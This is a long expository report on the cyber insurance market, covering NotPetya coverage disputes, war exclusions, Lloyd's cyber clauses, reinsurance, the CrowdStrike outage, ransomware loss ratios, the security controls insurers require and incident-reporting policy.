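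Some losses took a long time to appear. FedEx first disclosed a cost of $300 million, but Verisk's *PCS cyber catastrophe NotPetya's tail* later put it at about $1 billion. It also described a shareholder lawsuit over the attack on FedEx's subsidiary TNT Express. Such a suit could lead to claims on the insurance that protects a company's directors. Small losses also turned up in professional liability and kidnap and ransom policies. An insurer that counted only its cyber policies would have missed most of what it owed.

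### Merck's property policies

When NotPetya struck, Merck had 26 "all risks" property policies, which cover any cause of damage that they do not exclude. The policies had been in force for less than four weeks. They defined physical damage to include the "destruction, distortion or corruption of any computer data", so they did address damaged data, but it was unclear whether an exclusion written for wars applied to a cyberattack.

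That exclusion denied coverage for losses caused by "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. Merck reported its loss in July 2017, and the insurers first raised the exclusion in March 2018. Merck sued on 2 August 2018, and most of the insurers formally refused to pay later that month. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded with high confidence that people working for Russia were very likely responsible, which Merck disputed.

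The insurers argued that "hostile" covers any government act that shows ill will or a desire to harm. The wording gave them some support, since the exclusion applied in peacetime and listed hostile acts separately from warlike ones. Merck replied that American courts read exclusions narrowly, and that no court had ever applied one like this to a cyberattack. The trial court ruled for Merck on 6 December 2021. It noted that the insurers "did nothing to change the language" even though cyberattacks had become common.

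On 1 May 2023 the Appellate Division agreed, holding that the exclusion required military action. In one of the earlier cases it compared, a war exclusion applied to a milk plant near Saigon that burned down after a military flare drifted onto it. In another, an exclusion did not apply to a Pan Am airliner seized by two armed hijackers and then blown up in an airport. So a war exclusion could apply to civilian property if a military operation caused the damage.

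The judges described NotPetya as wholly outside the context of any armed conflict. This is the most debatable part of the ruling, because the insurers linked the attack to the fighting in eastern Ukraine, which had been going on since 2014. But the court did not need to decide who was responsible, and it declined to say which cyberattacks, if any, the exclusion would cover.

Nearly $700 million of cover, about 40% of the total, was still in dispute at that stage. Merck had sued more than 30 insurers, and its lawyers at Covington (2023) reported that more than 20 had settled. The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed to hear the others' appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024) reports that the last three insurers settled on 3 January 2024, just before the hearing. The terms are confidential, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles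 Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024).

### Mondelez and Zurich

The snack company Mondelez had a similar dispute with one insurer, Zurich. Mondelez said that NotPetya had permanently disabled 1,700 of its servers and 24,000 laptops, and had cost it more than $100 million. Its property policy expressly covered damage to data and software from "the malicious introduction of a machine code or instruction", and its war exclusion was almost the same as Merck's.

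Zurich first agreed to advance $10 million, then refused cover on 1 June 2018 because of the exclusion. It withdrew that refusal in July but refused again on 9 October. Mondelez sued in Illinois the next day.

The case reached a jury trial in October 2022. Besides the exclusion, the jury had to consider how many events had occurred, because Mondelez said separate releases had disabled two sets of servers on 22 and 27 June. If a policy has a limit for each event, two events can double the maximum payout. The parties settled on 27 October, the day the trial was due to close (Wood, 2022, *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*).

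Craig Dunn of the broker Aon was not surprised by the settlement. He told *The Record*, in *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit*, that Mondelez had felt it was in a fairly strong position, and that NotPetya had left the whole market thinking its war exclusions were unfit for purpose. Neither case produced a ruling from a state's highest court, and each took more than five years to resolve, which is too long for a company that needs the insurance money to rebuild its network.

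### The end of silent cover

British regulators had noticed the problem before NotPetya. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, reviewed the industry between October 2015 and June 2016 and proposed new expectations that November. It published the final version, *Cyber insurance underwriting risk* (2017), eight days after the attack. It told insurers to assess their silent cover and reduce any that they had not intended to provide. They could charge for the risk, cap it or exclude it. They also had to test their finances against extreme events, including ones that hit several kinds of policy at once.

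Most insurers were slow to act. *Cyber underwriting risk* (Sweeney, 2019), a letter from the regulator to chief executives, reported that insurers' estimates of their silent exposure in property and some other lines ranged from nothing to the full policy limits. Some thought a cyber event could cost them as much as a major natural catastrophe in the United States. Insurers blamed their slowness on a lack of data, a difficult market and pressure from brokers. An insurer that excluded cyber losses before its competitors could lose customers.

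Lloyd's of London is a marketplace where many groups of underwriters sell insurance under common rules, so it could change the terms for all of them at once. On 4 July 2019 it ordered them to state in every policy whether cyber losses were covered, starting with property policies (Dunn, 2019, *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures*). The Lloyd's Market Association then supplied model wording in *Property and Marine Cyber Clauses* (2019).

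| Date | Step | Time since NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2017 | The British regulator publishes its expectations on silent cover | 8 days |
| 30 January 2019 | The regulator asks for action plans by the middle of the year | 1 year 7 months |
| 4 July 2019 | Lloyd's orders underwriters to include or exclude cyber losses | 2 years |
| 13 November 2019 | Model clauses for property and marine policies appear | 2 years 5 months |
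| 1 January 2020 | The Lloyd's order takes effect for new and renewed property policies | 2 years 6 months |
| 16 August 2022 | Lloyd's announces exclusions for state-backed attacks | 5 years 2 months |
| 31 March 2023 | The exclusions become compulsory in standalone cyber policies | 5 years 9 months |

The actual delay was longer than these dates show, because a policy that began in December 2019 could keep its old wording for another year. Lloyd's planned to extend the order to liability insurance and reinsurance during 2020 and 2021.

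The change made contracts clearer, but it could leave large companies with much less cover. Merck had up to $1.75 billion of property insurance and $250 million of cyber insurance. If its property insurers had excluded cyberattacks, it would have had $250 million of cover for a loss of $1.4 billion. A company in that position has more reason to limit the damage an attack can do, for example by dividing its network into separate parts. But the regulator aimed to keep insurers solvent and give their customers certainty about their cover, and it is unclear whether customers' security improved.

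### Exclusions for state-backed attacks

Once property insurers began to exclude cyberattacks, cyber insurers would bear most of the cost of another NotPetya. In August 2022 Lloyd's told underwriters to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. According to Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023), this may have made Lloyd's policies inconsistent with those sold elsewhere, although the large reinsurer Munich Re supported the change.

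Underwriters wrote many different clauses in response. Turk (2024), in *State backed cyber attack wordings*, sorts them into seven types. The main differences concern attacks in wartime and attacks that "significantly impair" a state, which roughly means that they stop it from functioning properly. Suppose a state-backed attack cripples Ukraine and spreads to an American company's factory in Ohio. Whether the policy covers the factory's losses depends on the clause:

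| Clause | The attack is not part of a war | The attack is part of a war between other states |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Excluded | Excluded |
| Type 2 | Excluded | Excluded |
| Type 3 | Covered | Excluded |
| Type 4 | Covered | Covered |

If the attack did not significantly impair any state and was not part of a war, only Type 1 would exclude the loss. Type 5 resembles Types 2 and 3 but has a different test for how serious the attack must be. Types 6 and 7 are for clauses that did not meet the 2022 rules. Lloyd's stopped allowing Type 4 in policies starting from January 2025, although underwriters could still offer wartime cover as a separate, explicit product.

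These clauses are much better suited to cyberattacks than Merck's exclusion was, but the insurer still has to show that a state was behind the attack. It may also have to show how badly the attack affected a foreign government. Kroll's finding about Russia was an opinion that Merck contested, and intelligence agencies may not want to disclose their evidence in an insurance case.

The exclusions also deal with only part of the accumulation risk. Turk acknowledges that some state-backed attacks pose no systemic risk and that systemic risk can have other causes. A criminal gang could do damage through a popular program's updates as effectively as a government could, and the program's maker could do the same by accident.

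### Reinsurers and investors

Cyber insurers pass much of their remaining risk to reinsurers. They passed on 40% of their premiums in 2020 and 46% by January 2021, and Swiss Re estimated the share at about half. According to an industry figure quoted by Woods and Wolff, the four largest reinsurers had close to 80% of the market for affirmative cyber cover. If both figures are right, about 40% of all cyber premiums went to four companies. Many insurers that appeared to be spreading their risk were passing it to the same few reinsurers.

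About 95% of cyber reinsurance in 2017 was quota share, in which the insurer and reinsurer split both premiums and claims. These contracts often cap what the reinsurer pays, for example at 400% of its premiums. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and splits premiums and claims equally with a reinsurer. If a catastrophe causes $600 million of claims, each side's half is $300 million. But the cap limits the reinsurer to four times its $50 million of premiums, or $200 million. The insurer pays the other $400 million, eight times the premiums it kept.

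Excess of loss contracts, which pay only for losses above a set level, are meant for this situation. They have become more common since 2017, but reinsurers have been reluctant to sell them because nobody knows how large a cyber catastrophe could be. Sweeney found that some insurers doubted the contracts would cover silent cyber losses, while others were confident they would but had little evidence.

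Through quota share contracts, reinsurers can see the claims, policy wordings and risk assessments of many insurers, an advantage the US government failed to create with its proposed repository. Reinsurers could combine this information to learn which security controls work. However, insurers record their data in different ways, and claims reports may leave out details that could be used in a lawsuit. A large reinsurer can also change insurers' policies. According to one report, a major reinsurer took steps to make its customers adopt a broad enough war exclusion.

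Some insurers have instead sold catastrophe bonds to investors. These bonds pay regular interest, and investors get their money back at the end of the term unless a defined catastrophe occurs. If one does, the insurer keeps some or all of the money to pay claims. The interest rate can be around 15% to compensate investors for this risk.

Beazley, a London insurer, issued the first bond covering only cyber risk in January 2023, for $45 million. Woods and Wolff list six more issued that year by Beazley, AXIS, Swiss Re and Chubb, which brought the total to about $437 million. Payouts on most of the bonds depended on the issuer's own losses. Swiss Re's would pay out only if cyber losses across the US industry exceeded $9 billion, about three times the insured cost of NotPetya worldwide.

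The market has grown since, and Beazley raised another $160 million and $210 million in 2024. But it is still small: the 2023 total was just over 1% of the $38.2 billion market for natural catastrophe bonds in June 2022. Investors can use long records of storms and earthquakes to price natural catastrophe bonds, but the models of cyber catastrophes are new and disagree widely. Because the market is small, a cyber catastrophe could not seriously harm the wider financial markets through these bonds.

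### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems. No attacker was involved, so an exclusion for state-backed attacks could not apply.

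Parametrix, which sells insurance against cloud outages, estimated that the Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of that, or about $0.5–1.1 billion. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, put the worldwide insured loss at $400 million to $1.5 billion. Both estimates came from models and were published within about a week, before insurers had dealt with most claims.

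Even the top of CyberCube's range was only about a tenth of the roughly $15 billion that insurers collected in cyber premiums each year. The insured cost was also well below that of NotPetya, although many more companies had cyber insurance by 2024. One reason is that standard cyber policies typically cover only outages of eight hours or longer, as Woods and Wolff note. Companies that restarted their computers the same day often had nothing to claim, and large companies also had high deductibles.

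The outage was therefore a fairly easy test for insurers. It showed that one supplier could stop thousands of firms at once, but that supplier wanted to fix the problem and knew how. An attacker who controlled the same updates might have destroyed data, as NotPetya did, and kept the computers out of action for weeks.

It also exposed a difficulty with using insurance to improve security. By 2024 many insurers required customers to install software that monitors their computers for intruders, which CrowdStrike sells. Such software can make each customer safer, but if most customers choose one of a few products, the requirement also increases the number of customers that a single fault can affect. An insurer that judges each application separately will miss this shared risk, even though it sees the improvement in each customer's security.

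### Should governments pay for the largest losses?

A government backstop is a public promise to pay losses beyond what private insurers can bear. The main American precedent is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the September 11 attacks. If the Treasury certifies an attack as terrorism and the losses are large enough, the government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible.

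The Treasury confirmed in 2016 that the programme could include cyber policies. But the Treasury can certify an attack only if it is violent or dangerous and intended to coerce the public or influence the government. An attack on Ukraine that spread to American companies by accident would be hard to fit into this definition, and an outage like CrowdStrike's would not qualify.

Supporters of a separate cyber backstop argue that private insurers cannot hold enough capital for the worst events. In the tests Sweeney describes, insurers' losses on affirmative cyber policies alone could reach several times their annual cyber premiums. Insurers have responded to this risk with limits and exclusions, which leave customers without cover for the attacks most likely to overwhelm them. With a backstop, insurers could offer that cover again. The government could also require firms that benefited to meet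 minimum security standards, which would give it some of the influence over security that it had hoped insurers would have.

Opponents reply that the losses so far do not justify public money. NotPetya caused about $10 billion of damage, compared with $113 billion for Hurricane Ian in 2022. But insurers collect far less premium income to cover cyber losses than property losses, and the worst cyberattack so far may be a poor guide to the worst possible one.

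A stronger objection is moral hazard among insurers themselves. Suppose many of an insurer's customers depend on one supplier, whose failure would cost the insurer $400 million. If the government pays everything above $100 million without charge, the insurer bears only a quarter of the loss. It can offer low prices to more of the supplier's customers and leave taxpayers with most of the added risk. Charging insurers for the backstop would reduce this problem, but the government would need to estimate the chance of a cyber catastrophe, which reinsurers find difficult.

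In June 2022 the Government Accountability Office recommended that the Treasury and CISA assess whether a federal insurance response was needed. The Treasury asked for public comments that September, and the White House promised to explore the idea in its March 2023 cybersecurity strategy. As of 2026, this work had not led to a dedicated federal scheme.

A backstop is not the insurance industry's main request to government. In March 2026 Pain and Romanosky wrote that some cyber risks are "simply uninsurable" because the possible losses are too large or too uncertain. But their summary lists promoting common standards of basic security as the main priority for government. They see more scope for insurance to reduce routine incidents, many of which firms could prevent with measures such as a second login factor.

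## The ransomware losses of 2019 to 2021 and the controls insurers then required

Most of the insured cost of NotPetya fell on property insurers and a few very large companies. Cyber insurance changed because of losses from ransomware attacks, in which criminals targeted one firm at a time, encrypted its files and demanded payment for the key. By 2020, some of the biggest American cyber insurers were paying out more than they collected in premiums.

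Insurers had some warning. In May 2017, a month before NotPetya, the WannaCry worm spread ransomware to hundreds of thousands of computers. Woods and Moore cite a survey of 395 insurance professionals from that year, in which only 15% said that events like WannaCry had moderately or significantly affected underwriting, and 45% reported no effect.

### Why ransomware broke the data-breach policy

Data breaches mostly hit large organisations, because thieves who sell card numbers look for companies that store millions of them, but a ransomware gang can make money from any firm that cannot work without its computers. According to Actuarial Post's *Cyber insurers saw 10 percent losses due to Ransomware*, the broker Aon found that losses in 2019 came from companies of all sizes, especially small businesses.

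Insurers had often charged small businesses a flat price because they assumed attacks on them were rare and cheap. In one filing, an insurer set a premium of $153 against an expected loss of about $100. If ransomware doubled both the chance and the cost of an attack, the expected loss would rise to about $400, and the insurer would pay out $2.60 for every dollar it collected.

Data breaches had mostly led to legal costs, but a ransomware victim loses income from the first day and has to rebuild its systems whether or not it pays the ransom. Many policies already covered these direct losses, so insurers had to pay claims under terms they had written when such claims were uncommon. On their application forms, insurers had asked mainly about personal data, so a manufacturer with few customer records and no working backups would have looked like a good risk.

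Ransoms rose quickly too. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with the gangs, put the average payment at $41,198 in the third quarter of 2019 and $84,116 in the fourth, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cyber Insurers Face Changing Landscape; Top 20 Cyber Insurers* (2020). Gangs then began to steal files before locking them and to threaten to publish them, so even a victim with perfect backups could have a reason to pay.

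The growth rate of attacks is uncertain because most victims had no duty to report them. In its *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2021), the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, cited both a 62% increase since 2019 and a 400% increase in 2020 alone.

### Loss ratios from 2018 to 2022

Insurers report their cyber premiums and claims to the NAIC, and Woods and Wolff compiled the loss ratios of the largest. Eleven insurers have figures for all five years:

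| Insurer | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chubb | 28.6% | 27.7% | 61.0% | 76.9% | 53.8% |
| Fairfax | 23.4% | 51.6% | 55.7% | 51.9% | 54.0% |
| AXA | 57.2% | 65.7% | 98.2% | 86.5% | 66.2% |
| Tokio Marine | 30.5% | 17.1% | 51.1% | 43.8% | 57.8% |
| Travelers | 22.5% | 32.1% | 85.5% | 72.7% | 34.8% |
| AIG | 36.1% | 55.4% | 100.6% | 130.6% | 47.6% |
| CNA | 26.8% | 33.2% | 105.7% | 87.5% | 26.5% |
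| AXIS | 7.1% | 18.5% | 46.2% | 105.2% | 85.9% |
| Beazley | 7.8% | 22.0% | 47.9% | 38.7% | 19.6% |
| Sompo | 56.7% | 29.3% | 114.1% | 54.3% | 50.1% |
| Hartford | 16.4% | 31.6% | 25.4% | 16.3% | 15.5% |
| **Median** | 26.8% | 31.6% | 61.0% | 72.7% | 50.1% |

Woods and Wolff report medians of 23.4% for 2018 and 76.9% for 2021, but the longer table from which they drew these figures gives 25.1% and 72.7%. That table also lists Liberty Mutual's results a year late. Moving them back a year raises the 2021 median to 76.9% but leaves the 2018 median at 25.1%.

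These medians depend heavily on which insurers they include. In the regulators' figures, the median for the 20 largest groups was 48% in 2020 (NAIC (2021)) and 62% in 2021 (NAIC). The loss ratio for the whole market in 2020 was 67%, well above that year's median, because several of the biggest insurers had the highest loss ratios. *Number of US Cyber Insurers, Premiums, and Loss Ratio Grew in 2020* reports Aon's analysis that this was 22 percentage points higher than in 2019.

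An insurer can lose money with a loss ratio well below 100%, since it also has to pay its staff and brokers. Tokio Marine HCC (2023), a cyber insurer, thought the market as a whole had probably lost money on standalone cyber policies in both 2020 and 2021.

### Higher prices, lower limits and required controls

Insurers raised prices before they understood the risk of ransomware. One insurer reported changing its ransomware underwriting after the losses of 2020, but said "it was from my understanding and not from real data". In broker surveys cited by the NAIC, prices rose by 10–30% in the last quarter of 2020, and renewals cost 18% more on average in the first quarter of 2021. In some industries, insurers cut the most they would pay from $10 million to $5 million. They also raised deductibles and put lower caps, called sub-limits, on particular kinds of loss.

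Premiums more than doubled, from $4.1 billion in 2020 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to the NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025). Almost none of this growth came from new customers. US-based insurers had slightly fewer policies in force in 2022 than in 2020, but their average premium per policy rose from about $690 to $1,850. Higher prices may not explain all of that increase, because the average also rises if more customers buy larger policies.

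Insurers also started to turn away firms without certain security controls. The main ones work at different stages of an attack:

- Multi-factor login asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so that a stolen password is not enough to get in. Pain and Romanosky report that 45% of the 2024 ransomware claims at Coalition, a cyber insurance agency, began with a virtual private network and 18% with remote desktop software. Staff use both to connect from outside the office.
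- Endpoint detection software watches each computer for signs of an intruder. It can give a firm time to act between the break-in and the locking of its files.
- Backups let a firm restore its files without buying the key, provided that the attackers cannot reach the backups as well. They do nothing about the threat to publish stolen data.

The insurer Allianz, for example, refused to cover an airport that had weak backup management, little oversight of its suppliers and no multi-factor login for remote access.

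A refusal is a much stronger incentive than a small discount. A firm that cannot get cover may lose business, because some companies require their suppliers to have cyber insurance. In the 2010s such a firm could have gone to a more lenient insurer. After 2020 most insurers were losing money in the same way at the same time, so they each tightened their terms without needing to coordinate.

### Scans, specialist agencies and cloud data

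Insurers still relied on questionnaires, but they needed a way to check the answers. Much of the new technology for this came from managing general agents, which choose customers and set premiums on behalf of the insurers that bear most of the risk. The cyber insurance specialists Coalition, At-Bay and Resilience ask an applicant for its email domain and scan its systems over the internet. These scans cost far less than the $20,000 assessments of the early 2000s.

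This works best for small firms, which tend to use the same few products. An agency with thousands of such customers can learn which products and settings lead to claims. Large companies are harder to learn from because they have custom systems and there are fewer of them. At-Bay moved from 32nd place among US cyber insurers in 2023 to seventh in 2024. The regulators' figures understate the agencies' share, because much of their business appears under the names of other insurers (Reinsurance News).

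Some insurers also get data directly from cloud companies such as Google and Microsoft, with the customer's agreement. Each source has different gaps:

| Source | What an insurer can learn | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Backups, training and internal rules, as the firm describes them | Whether the answers are true, and whether they stay true |
| Outside scan | Exposed remote access, outdated software, signs of infection | The internal network, the backups, most staff behaviour |
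| Specialist agency's claims and decoy systems | Which weaknesses criminals are using against many firms | Weaknesses peculiar to one firm's own systems |
| Cloud provider's data | Whether settings such as multi-factor login are switched on | Everything the firm runs elsewhere |

Cloud data is probably the most reliable of these, because it is not self-reported and the insurer can collect it all year. But few customers could use it at first, because Google's partnership was open only to US companies with revenue between $500 million and $5 billion. Such a partnership may also encourage an insurer's customers to use the same cloud provider, which adds to accumulation risk.

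Scanning lets insurers act during the policy as well as before it. In March 2024, insurers warned customers about a flaw in Citrix software that ransomware gangs could use, and told them how to fix it. Farhane (2026), in *The evolution of cyber insurance*, describes AXA XL screening customers throughout the policy. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, would like insurers to do the same for AI agents. Such warnings only help firms that act on them, and in one survey cited by Pain and Romanosky, nearly a third of respondents did not know whether their policy included free security services.

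Security vendors can see even more than insurers can, at least about their own products, and from 2014 some began selling warranties that pay customers after a successful attack. Woods and Wolff found that these warranties required stricter security than insurance did but often covered very little. The backup company Rubrik advertised a $5 million warranty but offered that amount only to customers storing five petabytes of data with it. Customers storing a tenth as much were offered $250,000 or less. A salesperson at another vendor boasted that the company had never paid a claim.

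### Did firms become safer?

The most striking result that Woods and Wolff cite comes from an insurance technology company that scanned its customers for weaknesses ransomware gangs were known to exploit and warned those that had them. Its ransomware claims fell by 65% between April and September 2020. Ransomware losses were rising across the industry that year, so a general lull in attacks is unlikely to explain the drop. But the company had a commercial interest in showing that its scans worked, the figure covers only six months, and there was no comparison group of similar firms that received no warning. The result suggests that the warnings helped, but the true effect could be much smaller.

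In an independent study summarised by Pain and Romanosky, Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen combined a large broker's records of US policies sold between 2019 and 2022 with data on attacks and security scores from outside scans. Firms at higher risk were more likely to buy insurance, as adverse selection predicts. Among firms surveyed in 2021 and 2022, those that rated their own security highly were more likely to get cover, while the outside scores made no significant difference. The scores also didn't meaningfully affect what small firms paid. Insurers limited their exposure mainly by capping cover.

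Ning found no sign that firms became riskier after buying insurance, whether measured by their scores or by later attacks. This is good evidence against serious moral hazard, but it is not evidence that insurance made firms safer. It also suggests that many insurers were ignoring some of the best data available, even at the height of the ransomware losses.

Other studies suggest that insurers' demands improve security, but their evidence is weak. A study of the controls that insurers look for found that organisations that regularly tested their response plans were significantly less likely to make a breach claim. Such organisations are likely to be careful in other ways too, so it's hard to say how much the testing helps. In a 2024 survey by Sophos, 76% of companies said they had invested in their defences in order to apply for insurance. In another survey, by Delinea, 96% said they had bought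 at least one security product before an insurer approved them. Sophos and Delinea both sell security products. Even if the answers are accurate, they show only that insurers got firms to spend money, not that the spending prevented attacks.

That leaves the market's own results, which improved sharply in 2022. The table combines premiums from the NAIC with loss ratios from Tokio Marine HCC and the rating agency AM Best:

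| Year | Premiums of US-based insurers | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $2.8 billion | 67% |
| 2021 | $4.8 billion | about 68% |
| 2022 | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2023 | $7.2 billion | 42% |
| 2024 | $7.1 billion | about 49% |
| 2025 | $7.5 billion | 53% |

Tokio Marine HCC credits the 2022 recovery to higher prices and better underwriting, though prices alone could account for it. Premiums rose by 50% that year, so if claims costs had stayed the same, the loss ratio would have fallen from 68% to 45%, the actual figure for 2022. This calculation is rough because insurers base loss ratios on premiums earned during the year rather than premiums written, but total claims costs clearly did not collapse.

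Claims might still have risen without the new controls. But Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Woods and Wolff suggested that the war may have disrupted ransomware gangs. They thought it was too early to tell whether insurers or outside events deserved the credit.

The next year is a slightly better test, because attacks picked up again. Risk & Insurance's *U.S. Cyber Insurance Market Slows, Adapts in 2023* reports that first-party claims rose 50%. Yet the loss ratio fell a little further while premiums barely changed, so the average claim must have cost much less. AM Best attributed this to better security among customers and to more of them refusing to pay ransoms, which is easier for a firm with good backups.

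Even this evidence is incomplete. Tokio Marine HCC's *Cyber Market Report 2024* warns that reported losses for cyber cover sold inside wider policies leave out costs that emerge after the year ends, which can add 50% or more to the total. The reported ratio of 35.5% for those policies in 2023 could therefore end up above 53%.

Insurers can also improve their results without making anyone safer. Suppose half of a group of firms have multi-factor login and a 1% annual chance of an attack, while the rest have a 3% chance. An insurer that covers them all expects claims from 2% of its customers. If it refuses the firms without multi-factor login, its claims rate drops to 1%, although every firm is as safe as before. The number of policies fell by about 270,000 in 2021, so some of the improvement may well have come this way. Higher deductibles also remove small claims from the figures. ProgramBusiness'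 *US Cyber Loss Ratios Returned to 2019 Levels in 2022* reports that claims per standalone policy had fallen for three straight years, but Aon, which produced the figures, cautioned that they covered only insured claims.

The required controls probably made some firms safer, particularly small ones that would not otherwise have bought them. The size of the effect is unknown, and insurers recovered mainly because they raised prices.

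### What the claims payments did

Insurance paid for much of the damage. Pain and Romanosky present data from the US, Canada and Britain in which average payouts to small and medium-sized firms covered close to 70% of the cost of an incident. About half of claims spending went on crisis services such as lawyers, investigators and public relations. The broker Willis Towers Watson analysed 4,650 claims and found that 92% of the potential losses its clients reported fell within their cover.

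Regulators' figures from the NAIC show that insurers closed only 9,941 claims with a payment in 2024 and 28,555 without one. This does not necessarily conflict with the 92%, because a policy can cover a type of loss and still pay nothing when the loss is smaller than the deductible. Also, many of the unpaid claims were on excess policies, which pay only after the policies beneath them run out. Excluding excess policies, insurers paid about 35% of the claims they closed.

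A more serious charge is that insurers' money encouraged the gangs. Suppose a victim can pay $500,000 for the decryption key or spend $2 million rebuilding its systems. If the policy covers both, the insurer saves $1.5 million by paying the ransom, whereas an uninsured firm might not have $500,000 to pay. The ransom funds the gang's next attack and gives it a reason to demand more. Most of the resulting losses will fall on other insurers' customers or on uninsured firms, so insurers could make ransomware worse overall even though each saves money by paying.

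The argument is plausible and fits the rise in ransoms in 2019, but it fits later years less well. There were about 30% more cyber policies in 2024 than in 2019, yet the average ransom paid by Aon's US clients fell by 77% in 2024. Verizon's 2025 breach report found that 64% of victims refused to pay. Insurers may have contributed to these results by requiring backups, supplying negotiators and capping reimbursements. However, none of these figures compares insured victims with similar uninsured ones, so they cannot show whether ransoms would have been lower without insurance.

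### Premiums, prices and conditions up to 2026

The NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2024) puts worldwide cyber insurance premiums at $16.66 billion in 2023, of which the United States accounted for $9.84 billion, or 59%. US premiums then fell to $9.14 billion in 2024, the first decline on record. Some sources mistakenly give the world total of about $16 billion as the size of the US market.

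Global estimates vary by a billion dollars or more. The NAIC's next report gives nearly $15 billion for 2024, a 7% increase, which is inconsistent with a 2023 total of $16.66 billion. The two reports used different outside estimates. For 2025, Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026) cites a Munich Re estimate of just over $16 billion.

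American totals also depend on whether they include foreign insurers. US-based insurers alone collected $7.1 billion in premiums in 2024 and $7.5 billion in 2025. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026) attributes most of that increase to one insurer moving existing business to an American company. Asia Insurance Post's *U.S. cyber insurance market bounces back, raises underwriting risk* (2026) reports a more optimistic finding from the rating agency Fitch, that premiums grew by nearly 11% because there were more policies. But some of those policies may not have been new, because moving business onshore also adds its existing policies to the American count.

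By one estimate, cyber insurance rates worldwide were 22% lower in 2025 than at their peak in mid-2022. In the United States, prices fell for the eighth quarter in a row in the first quarter of 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). The loss ratio rose above 50% in 2025 for the first time since the ransomware surge. Christopher Graham of AM Best told Reinsurance News that prices had risen immediately in response to the surge, but this time they were falling faster as losses rose.

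Claims are changing again. AM Best sees more claims from third parties, as law firms contact data breach victims and bring more class actions, each on behalf of fewer people. Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) reports that Chubb's average claim from large businesses nearly doubled in cost, partly because of lost business and partly because of privacy lawsuits. Multi-factor login and backups help less with a lawsuit over how a company uses its customers' data than with ransomware.

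Some of the conditions from 2021 have loosened. By late 2024 the market was favourable enough that many American buyers were seeking higher limits and lower deductibles. The security requirements appear to have outlasted the high prices, and applicants generally still need basic controls. Insurers can now check these controls fairly cheaply, and a firm that already has multi-factor login gains little by choosing an insurer that doesn't require it.

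## The turn to compulsory incident reporting from 2022

By the mid-2020s insurers could check fairly cheaply whether a firm had multi-factor login, but they had much less evidence of how many attacks it stopped. Better evidence would have to come from victims, most of whom didn't report attacks. In January 2023 the FBI announced that it had secretly entered the systems of Hive, a ransomware gang with more than 1,500 victims, and had found that only about 20% of them had gone to law enforcement. In the Computer Security Institute's 1996 survey, just under 17% of victims had reported intrusions. The two figures cover different kinds of victim, but they don't suggest that decades of appeals for cooperation had achieved much.

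### Why voluntary sharing fell short

A firm that reports an attack takes on legal risk, while most of the benefit goes to others. Chris Butera, a senior official at the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, said that "one organization's detection is another's protection" (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). But a description of what went wrong can help the firm's customers sue it, which is why breach lawyers had been keeping such descriptions out of writing.

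Insurers had claims records, but as competitors they had reason not to share them. Suppose one insurer has 500 past claims and nine smaller ones have 50 each. If they all pool their records, each can learn from 950 claims. Each small insurer then has 19 times as many as before, while the large one has less than twice as many and loses its data advantage over nine competitors. The large insurer has the least reason to join, but without it the pool has only 450 claims.

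Even insurers willing to share claims data needed a common format. If one insurer records an attack as ransomware, another as lost business and a third as a phishing email, nobody can combine their claims data until the insurers agree on categories and recode the old files.

### Sharing centres and the insurers' own pool

The oldest voluntary bodies are the information sharing and analysis centres, which a 1998 presidential directive encouraged each critical industry to set up. The banks founded theirs in 1999. Members send in technical signs of an attack, such as the internet address it came from, and the centre passes these on, often without naming the victim. A bank can block the address the day it receives it, but the address is of little use to an underwriter because it doesn't show what the attack cost or which security control failed.

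In 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act to reduce the legal risk of sharing threat information. As Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains, the act protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other. It lapsed at the end of September 2025 for about six weeks, during a government shutdown. Since then Congress has renewed it only for short periods, because Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, wants any long renewal to include a provision on free speech.

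The protection is still in force in early December 2026, but the current stopgap runs only until 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Three dozen business groups have asked for another ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

The uncertainty may have done less harm than the groups fear. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share. Existing members have contracts and habits that don't depend on each renewal, so a longer lapse could have a larger effect than the first.

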